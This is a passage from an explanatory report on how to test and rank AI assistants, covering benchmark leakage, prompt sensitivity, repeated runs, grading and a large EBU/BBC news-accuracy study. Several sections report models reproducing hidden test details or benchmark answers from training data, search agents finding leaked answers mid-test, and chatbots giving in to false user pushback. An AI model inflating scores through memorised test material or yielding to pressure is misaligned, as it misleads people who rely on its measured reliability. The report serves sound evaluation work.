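Leaks do more damage when the test has mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes, for example by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned.

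That makes 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that hadn't been trained on details of the hidden tests could score at most about 84% if it failed all 82. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, and any model that scored much higher would probably have done so by reproducing those details from its training data.

OpenAI found signs of this in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the task didn't, along with the approximate software version that introduced it.

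OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's ID.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too, so replacing a leaked test doesn't guarantee a sound one. A quiz about consumer rights can have the same problem. If its answer key is wrong, it penalises every assistant that answers correctly and rewards any that has seen the key.

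A simpler way to look for leaks is to hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the missing parts considerably more often for questions from established benchmarks than for newly generated ones. They also got some of the new ones right, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question.

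### What a leak does to a score

The most direct recent evidence of leaks comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which examines four base models (models that have completed only the first stage of training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models reproduced other questions from the same benchmark word for word, with the correct answers, though none of that text was in the prompt.

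ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
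| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Marking leaked questions wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last, but the new order isn't necessarily more accurate, because this scoring assumes that the model couldn't have answered those questions without the leak. On OpenBookQA, 14.6% of the questions did not leak, and ERNIE earned 14.2 percentage points of its score from them. It therefore got about 97% of the unleaked questions right, almost the same as its 98.6% on the whole benchmark. On GSM8K, it got about 86% of the unleaked questions right and 92% of the leaked ones.

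These figures don't rule out the possibility that leaked questions raised ERNIE's scores either. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it exactly, so ERNIE may have seen many of the "unleaked" questions too. It almost certainly trained on these benchmarks, but measuring how much that raised its scores would require new questions of the same difficulty.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looks for tuning by making small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of each drop might be because the changed tasks were harder. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a music task, it gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests, which is harder to explain innocently.

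### Answers found during the test

An assistant with web search can find a leaked answer even if the question was never in its training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three Perplexity agents on public benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. The effect on the total score would be about half a percentage point (3% of 15), which could change the order of two assistants with close scores but couldn't explain a large lead. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved these copies.

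Medical exam questions leak much more, because revision websites and forums repeat them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini Deep Research on 100 such questions. For 60 of them, Gemini visited a page with both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked pages can't have raised its score by much. Some of the answers may already have been in its training data, since the questions had been public for years.

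Wang and colleagues found that search-time contamination raised scores by up to 4% across six medical benchmarks. They did most of this work with Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent. On the benchmark with the most leakage, the agent found answers on the web to nearly a quarter of the questions.

Leakage also differs between products. *TaxoBench* (2026) gave seven research agents 72 tasks each, with answers taken from published surveys of scientific literature. The agents retrieved the source survey 119 times. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 77 of these and OpenAI's o3 for 4. The weakest agents retrieved the source survey most often, so a high leakage count doesn't necessarily mean an inflated rank.

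The best way to find out how much a leak matters is to remove it and run the question again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, after finding 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. With the leaks blocked, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Some testers block leaks from the start. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a filter that screens the agent's searches and results, removing known leaking websites and words that identify the benchmark. This requires control over the search tool, which testers usually don't have in a consumer app, and it would change the product that people use. For consumer apps, it is more practical to keep the questions off the web, then open the links in each reply to check for copies of the questions.

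### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret questions | Copies can't enter training data or search results through publication | Outsiders can't check the questions or the answer key |
| Freshly written questions | No model has seen them before the first test | They cost more and may be harder or contain new mistakes |
| Rotating sets | Tuning towards the last set helps less | Scores from different rounds are harder to compare |
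| Releasing old sets after use | Outsiders can check past results | The released questions are no longer safe to use |

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how much freshly written questions can change models' scores and rankings. The researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on facts then less than 90 days old. Without search, all the models tested got fewer than 2% right. With search, 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, while GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The top three models stayed the same, but the first two swapped places.

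Most of that drop may have nothing to do with leaked questions, because a model can know an old fact from its general training without having seen the test. Such knowledge is a nuisance for researchers who want to measure how well a model searches, but it is fine for someone who just wants a correct answer.

A consumer ranking therefore doesn't need to rely only on questions about recent facts, such as the same-day news questions Suzgun and colleagues used. Much of what people ask about tax, health or faulty goods hasn't changed for years. The tester can write a new case around an established rule, with a different salary, family or purchase. A model that understands the rule should still answer correctly, but having memorised an old question and its answer may not be enough.

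LiveBench, a general benchmark, rotates its questions and adds new ones every month. A consumer body that tests once or twice a year could replace most of its questions each time and keep a secret group for comparison.

Testers can also use rotation to measure leaks. They write 400 questions, choose 200 at random for the first round and keep the rest private and unused. In the next round they use all 400. If an assistant gets 85% of the first-round questions right and 78% of the new ones, the seven-point gap may come from exposure, though some of it could be chance.

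Researchers can also check for leaked test material by comparing models whose training data ended at different dates, since a model can't have trained on a document that appeared after its data ended. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used this comparison as an extra check. Its questions were about company reports, and the reports, questions and answers were kept off the public web until release.

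### Secrecy and outside checks

A tester can't keep a question secret from the company whose assistant answers it. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to several companies through APIs. They believed the companies didn't usually train on such data but couldn't verify this, so they kept back a small number of finished problems in case the others leaked. A tester who uses consumer apps should switch off any setting that allows the company to train on chats, but must still trust the company to honor that setting.

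Individual answers can also change once a company learns the questions. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions its search summaries had gotten wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. A tester who shows companies their systems' replies before publication should therefore not reuse any of those questions in later tests.

Secrecy also hides the tester's mistakes. Outsiders can't check whether a secret question is ambiguous or favours one country's rules, or whether its answer key is out of date. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks and grading tests were public, which is also how they got into training data.

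Releasing a sample is a partial solution. Zhang and colleagues published 50 of their problems, planned to release the code, and promised to release the full set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Fifty examples are enough for readers to judge the style and difficulty, but a tester who chooses the sample can leave out the worst questions. It is better to have someone else draw the sample at random after the test.

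An independent auditor can check the rest. A university department could read every question, answer and reply under a confidentiality agreement, mark some of the replies again and publish what it found. The auditor shouldn't work for any of the companies in the ranking. Readers still have to trust the auditor, but that is easier than trusting a tester whose questions nobody else has seen.

The tester can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file before the test starts. This is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. When the tester retires the question set and releases it, perhaps a year later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has removed inconvenient questions.

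## Asking each question in several wordings and more than once

If two people ask an assistant the same question in the same words a minute apart, one may get a right answer and the other a wrong one. This run-to-run variation occurs because the model generates its words partly at random, and a web search may return different pages the second time. The answer can also change when the question is worded or formatted differently, which is called prompt sensitivity. One reply to one wording is therefore a single sample of the replies the assistant might give to all the ways people might ask.

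### Right once and right every time

If an assistant has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly and each attempt is independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For an assistant with a 95% chance per attempt, the figure is 77%, so a 5-point gap on single attempts becomes an 18-point gap when all five answers must be correct. This probably helps explain why GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 grew so much when Kelly and colleagues required repeated success.

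However, an assistant that scores 90% on a whole test doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance on every question. It may miss the same questions every time, like the imaginary agent that always failed the same three office tasks, and real assistants seem to be closer to this pattern. In the Washington State University experiment, ChatGPT was right all ten times on 73% of the hypotheses. If it had had an equal, independent 80% chance on each hypothesis, that figure would have been only 11%.

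Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much the same with programming. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems. For 80% of the problems, on average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five. Its results varied on the other 20%, and identifying those problems requires running each one more than once.

### From formatting to typos

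Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts and saw accuracy differ by up to 76 points on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so a tester who used one format for every model could favour one of them by luck. *State of What Art?* (2024), by Mizrahi and colleagues, found that paraphrasing the instructions also changed scores and rankings. It recommends averaging over many wordings to measure robustness, but comparing each model at its best wording when a developer is choosing one for a product. A consumer ranking should use the average, because few users will search for the best wording.

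Some of this sensitivity came from crude marking. Many benchmarks use software that looks for an answer in a fixed form, or compares the probabilities the model gives to each option, without judging what the reply means. A correct answer in an unexpected form can therefore count as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and marked the replies both by these older methods and with another language model as judge. On a science quiz, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the older marking. The standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point with the judge. For the four open models, using the judge raised the average correlation between different templates' rankings from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means every template gives the same order.

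Better marking didn't remove the problem on GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of questions, where the same correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people marked a sample of replies by hand, 73% of the questions got the same mark under all 12 templates. The other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once, though these changes largely cancelled out in the averages.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions themselves by adding typos, stray characters and extra material, and by paraphrasing. People and a language model judged that 99.8% of the changes they checked kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many percentage points two leading models of 2025 dropped from their original scores, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

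| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures are probably a little too high. Each is the drop to the worst variant in its group, and the researchers ran each variant only once, so chance could explain part of the drop. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Still, a single change altered the order of the models in 63% of cases. Testers who write only tidy questions may also miss the effect of typos, which people often make on phones.

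GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that a language model may standardise the wording and so make a question easier. Paraphrases written by people would be a better test.

### The Stanford news audit

The audit by Suzgun and colleagues shows how much a score can depend on whether the questions are well formed. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected each day's articles from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Gemini 3 Flash turned them into 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, 2,100 in total. Six chatbots answered every question with web search on, giving 12,600 replies.

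For four of those days, the researchers also altered questions from the US and Canada service by adding one subtle falsehood. One article reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead. A chatbot could choose a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

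| Chatbot | Accuracy, all 2,100 questions | Accuracy, questions with a falsehood | Noticed the falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The four chatbots in the second test scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions from those four days. All four did much worse on questions with a falsehood inserted, and GPT-5 barely beat the 17% expected from random guessing among six options. It did badly on all four days, with scores from 12% to 28%.

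Adding a falsehood to a question changes the right answer, so answering it is a different task from answering a paraphrase. The marking was also strict. Claude noticed the falsehood 78% of the time but was right only 46% of the time, because it sometimes identified the problem and then chose a wrong option. A user who saw the warning might have been better informed than the score suggests. Grok, by contrast, often found the correct facts without noticing the falsehood.

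Suzgun and colleagues tested each chatbot on only 100 altered questions, all in English, and describe the results as suggestive. Nobody knows how many real questions contain such mistakes. If one in ten did, Grok's accuracy on the US and Canada questions would fall from 96% to about 93% and GPT-5's from 88% to about 81%. The gap between them would grow from 8 points to 12, which is important but much smaller than the gap on the altered questions alone, 70% against 19%. Results for flawed questions belong in a separate table, as do results for questions about hoaxes.

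Language made a large difference too. Average accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often searched badly. For example, the BBC Hindi article behind one question gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language page that gave 10–12%. Across all languages, over 70% of errors came from finding no useful page or finding one with different details.

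Part of the Hindi gap may come from how the test was set up. BBC Hindi carried more local stories, which were harder in every language. The researchers also sent all the questions from servers in the US, which may have brought back more English pages, so a tester in Delhi could get a smaller gap.

Which model writes the questions might also matter. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them and also ranked first, 0.6 points ahead of Grok. Suzgun and colleagues warn readers not to draw strong conclusions from a gap that small.

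### Choosing a letter or writing an answer

People rarely give an assistant five options to choose from. Suzgun and colleagues took one day's questions in April and asked them both with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell 16 to 17 points, from 86.9% to about 70–71%. The weakest model, GPT-4o mini, lost 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11, but the ranking stayed the same. In this audit, multiple choice was good enough for ranking the chatbots but made all of them look more accurate than they would be in ordinary use.

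The ranking may have survived because some of the gaps were large. Smaller gaps did not survive a change of format in a medical test. An earlier study had reported that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. It had made the assistant choose a letter from A to D and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models in four formats:

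| Wording | Form of answer | Average accuracy | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 (85.8%) |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (86.7%) |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (87.5%) |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash (81.7%) |

The averages are within six points of each other, but a different model came first in each format. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in the original format and fifth of six when it answered patient-style messages in free text. With 60 cases and one or two runs of each, chance could explain many of these changes, so no single row is a good basis for naming a winner.

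Changing the answer format can reverse a model's answer to the same case. When the researchers described an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 attempts if asked to answer with a letter, but in all 25 if it answered in free text. Both Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats.

Free text doesn't always help, though. On the four clearest emergencies, the models' answers counted as not urgent enough 17% of the time in the original format, and 50% of the time when they replied freely to patient-style messages. All the free-text answers counted this way told the patient to be seen the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the markers had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and they chose the first. The marking therefore explains some of the measured difference, and the advice itself may explain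 some too.

Another medical study found that open questions drew much worse answers than closed ones. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 49 (19.6%) that were highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 40 of those 49 came from open-ended questions, which leaves 9 from closed ones.

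However, the study used different questions for its open and closed formats. The open ones usually asked for a list, which gives a chatbot more chances to include something bad. The researchers also wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they tested versions that were already old, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2, according to PsyPost. The study supports including open questions in a health test, but its percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants.

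### Testing with real users

Even a realistic question is usually better than what a worried person types. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Each participant had to name conditions that might be relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

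| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and were better at naming a relevant condition.

A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so the chatbots did worse than when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. Many participants also left the chatbot's correct suggestion out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants had to choose among them.

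Wording could matter a great deal to the chatbot's advice. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The order of the models also changed. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming a relevant condition when it had the full scenario, but it mentioned one in the largest share of conversations with users. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't prove that it was the best with users, but testing the models alone would have given no reason to suspect that it might be.

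Having another model play the patient would be much cheaper, and Bean and colleagues tried this. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results in each scenario also did little to predict how real people would do, and medical exam questions were no better at predicting real people's results.

The study took place in 2024, and today's assistants may well ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly. But we can't assume they have closed the gap, because a higher score on a complete scenario doesn't measure either skill.

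The cheapest way to improve a public ranking is to show each scenario to a few people, have them type what they would ask, and send the same messages to every assistant. This captures vague wording and missing details, but not what happens after the first reply. To test that, some participants need to hold whole conversations with randomly assigned assistants, and the tester should grade the decisions they reach. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per participant, so payments to all 1,298 people would come to about £2,900, before platform fees and the doctors' time. A consumer body could afford a smaller version for its health questions.

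Later messages can also push an assistant into an error. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a study that asked five chatbots about films and novels, including invented scenes with a reference to Hitler. When the researchers insisted in a follow-up message, agreement with the false claim rose by 28%. Claude resisted best, while Gemini and DeepSeek gave in nearly half the time. A tester can add a follow-up such as "Are you sure? I read the opposite" to some questions, as long as every assistant gets the same one.

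### Questions, wordings or repeats

Every extra wording or repeat uses replies that the tester could have used for new questions. Splitting the variation in the marks into three parts helps the tester choose between new questions, wordings and repeats. Some questions are harder than others (question variance, V_q). The same question can be easier in one wording than another (wording variance, V_w). The same wording can get different answers on different tries (repeat variance, V_r).

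Suppose an assistant answers one question nine times, three times in each of three wordings, and is right six times, for a score of 67%. If the correct answers split 3, 3 and 0 across the wordings, the wording probably matters. If they split 2, 2 and 2, most of the variation is between repeats of the same wording.

For a test with Q questions, W wordings of each question and R repeats of each wording, the variance of the final score is:

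(V_q + V_w ÷ W + V_r ÷ (W × R)) ÷ Q

The square root of this is the score's typical error. More repeats shrink only the last part, and more wordings shrink the last two. More questions shrink every part, since Q divides the whole sum.

Take an assistant with a true accuracy of 80%, for which V_q is 0.12 and V_w and V_r are 0.02 each. These values are invented. With 200 questions asked once, the typical error is 2.8 points. If the tester can afford 600 replies, there are several ways to spend them:

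| Plan | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| 600 questions, asked once | 1.6 points |
| 200 questions, three wordings each | 2.6 points |
| 200 questions, one wording, three repeats | 2.7 points |
| 100 questions, three wordings, two repeats of each | 3.6 points |

Tripling the number of questions cuts the error by more than 40%, while asking each question three times barely reduces it. In the programming test by Zhou and colleagues, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 14% for the typical model. They used a setting that made the models' word choice less random than in many tests, so repeats could help more elsewhere.

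In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) did a similar calculation for MMLU, a public multiple-choice test on many subjects. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score, and differences in wording for 2.7%. Asking every question three times in the same words produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new wordings once the questions ran out.

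Wording matters more when every question shares the same instruction, such as "Answer in one sentence". If that instruction suits one assistant, it may help that assistant on all 600 questions. Adding another 600 with the same instruction won't average out the advantage, so the comparison needs a second and third instruction. Repeating the questions won't reveal the advantage either. *How Many Prompts, Models, and Runs?* (2026) points out that agreement between runs applies only to the prompt and model that produced it.

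The formula treats all replies as equally expensive and new questions as free. In practice someone has to write each question and check its answer. Zhou and colleagues worked out the best number of repeats when questions have a cost, which for their data was:

R = 0.53 × √(cost of a question ÷ cost of a reply)

If a question takes an hour to prepare and an expert needs ten minutes to mark a reply, the ratio is 6 and the best number of times to ask it is 1.3, so asking once is about right. In an automated test where the ratio is 1,000, the best number is 17, but five would be nearly as good because the gains level off quickly.

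Repeats matter most when the tester cares about particular questions. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. When a tester wants to know how an assistant responds to one specific message about chest pain, V_q drops out, and only more wordings and repeats can make the result more precise. Many may be needed, because an assistant that gives a dangerous reply one time in 20 has a 77% chance of getting through five repeats without giving one.

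Comparing assistants on identical questions also makes repeats relatively more useful. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the question variance. The randomness between repeats doesn't cancel, so it makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons because they can reveal much smaller differences.

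A pilot can replace the invented values above with real ones. Thirty questions, each asked three times in each of three wordings, produce 270 replies per assistant, which is manageable if software marks them. If people mark them, two wordings and two repeats would cut the total to 120. Someone who hasn't seen the replies should first check that each rewording still has the same correct answer. A doctor who checked the 60 patient-style messages for Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that eight had changed the urgency or the content and needed replacing.

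## Grading the answers

A tester can compare replies with an answer key, have experts mark them against a rubric (a set of written criteria), or have another language model mark them.

An answer key works best for questions with one short answer, such as a date or a tax allowance. Suzgun and colleagues (2026) could score 12,600 multiple-choice replies this way, and anyone with the same key would get the same scores. Free text is harder to score because software that looks for "£20,000" rejects correct answers in an unexpected form and may accept wrong answers such as "the allowance is no longer £20,000".

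An answer key also misses answers that are technically correct but misleading. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Software checking for the number 25 would have given this full marks, but the source had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 events it recorded, so the right share was 86%, not 11%.

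Experts notice this kind of thing, but they need a rubric to mark consistently. Which?, for example, scored five criteria out of 20. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) classed a fault as a "significant issue" if it could materially mislead the reader, and as "some issues" if not. The accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts accuracy failures into types, including invented facts, out-of-date information, wrong chronology and wrong causes. Asking graders to name the type of each error makes their marks easier to check.

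Some errors are hard to grade even with a rubric. Perplexity generated an answer for Czech Radio stating that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it. That error may be minor in a general news answer but serious for a couple planning a surrogacy, so people testing AI on legal questions should decide how to grade such errors before marking starts.

An automated judge is a language model that receives the question, the reply and usually a rubric or a correct answer. It can mark thousands of replies in the time an expert needs for a few. It can check a reply against a known answer fairly easily. Without a known answer, judging whether a long news summary is true is much harder, because the judge may share the assistant's factual errors.

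### Blind marking and double marking

Human graders shouldn't know which assistant wrote a reply, but they may recognise its style even when the name is removed. To check, the tester can ask them afterwards to guess the assistant. With four assistants, random guesses would be right about 25% of the time, so a much higher figure means the blinding didn't work.

Double marking means that two people mark the same reply without seeing each other's marks. Suppose they check 100 replies for serious errors:

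| | Grader B: serious error | Grader B: no serious error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Grader A: serious error** | 12 | 8 |
| **Grader A: no serious error** | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 replies, which sounds good. But each grader flagged 20% of the replies, so two people flagging 20% at random would both flag a reply 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). They would agree on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

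kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders agreed on only 12 of the 28 replies that at least one of them flagged.

The same raw agreement can be much weaker evidence of consistent grading when errors are rare. If each grader flags only 10 replies and they agree on 84, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.11. A report of "84% agreement" is therefore of little use to readers without the share of replies flagged.

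The best time to find a low kappa is in a pilot, when the tester can still rewrite the rubric. In the main test, a third person can settle disputes, but the published kappa should be calculated from the marks graders gave before discussing them. The same grader should mark every assistant's reply to a given question, so that a strict grader is equally strict with all of them.

### The EBU and BBC study

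In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest recent test with human graders. Between 24 May and 10 June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some added questions of their own. 271 journalists marked 2,709 replies to the core questions and 353 to the extra ones.

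The organisers hid the assistants' names and briefed the journalists with definitions, worked examples and videos. They told the journalists to judge each reply by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it, so later developments wouldn't count against it. For each criterion, a journalist could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

Forty-five percent of the replies to core questions had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The last two columns below are calculated from the report's raw counts.

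| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy | Any factual inaccuracy, large or small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 46% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 45% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 50% |

Gemini is by far the worst assistant in the first column and the best in the third. It loses that lead in the last column because it made more small errors than the others. The third column also leaves out misquotation, which was a weak spot for Gemini. Of its replies with direct quotes, 20% had a significant problem with the quotes. With quotes included, each of the four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of replies, so the study gives little reason to prefer any of them for accuracy.

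Staff at each broadcaster reviewed every significant issue that a journalist flagged, checking that the journalist had evidence for it and had put it in the right category. A central team then did a further review. These checks catch false alarms but not errors that a journalist missed, so the real rates may be somewhat higher.

The methods appendix doesn't mention double marking or give a kappa, which matters because the share of replies with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each set had about 120 replies, so chance would typically shift a result by four or five points, far too little to explain the range. Assistants may be worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may grade more strictly.

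Two broadcasters working in English also got different results. The BBC found significant issues in 37% of replies, including those to its extra questions, and Germany's Deutsche Welle found them in 53%, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). If each had marked 30 of the replies the other collected, they would know how much of the gap came from differences in marking.

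Strict grading affects the overall percentages much more than the ranking, because every broadcaster marked all four assistants, and one that grades ChatGPT strictly presumably grades Gemini strictly too.

Marking every reply twice would have taken a great deal of time. Journalists said that a single reply could take several hours to check, especially when its sources were missing or didn't support its claims. But marking a sample twice would have been feasible. If each of the 271 journalists had marked one reply that a colleague had already marked, a tenth of the core set would have had two marks.

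### Asking for the broadcaster's own sources

Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The broadcasters wanted to see how assistants treat their journalism, and they didn't mark assistants down for using other sources. But few ordinary users type such a request, and it probably affected the results.

Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it, in phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources". Journalists found incorrect or unverifiable claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's replies and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU acknowledges that the request may have caused these claims.

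It is hard to say how much this hurt Gemini's rank. In 42% of its replies Gemini gave no direct link, and the study counted every such reply as having a significant sourcing issue. If the request caused all of Gemini's other sourcing faults but none of the missing links, Gemini would still have ranked last for sourcing without the request, with 42% against ChatGPT's 24%. But the request may have caused some of the missing links too. Asking a random half of the questions without the request would have shown its effect.

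The request led other assistants to make mistakes too. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. Perplexity probably wouldn't have made this error without the request.

Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. Someone who asked the same question a month later may have got an answer based on different sources.

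The graders also had a stake in the results, because they worked for publishers whose material the assistants use and whose readers the assistants may take away. EBU members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism, according to the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI.

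Hiding the names makes it difficult to act on a grudge against one company, though not impossible. The German broadcaster ARD noted that Gemini presented its sources oddly and inconsistently, so a journalist might have recognised it after a few replies.

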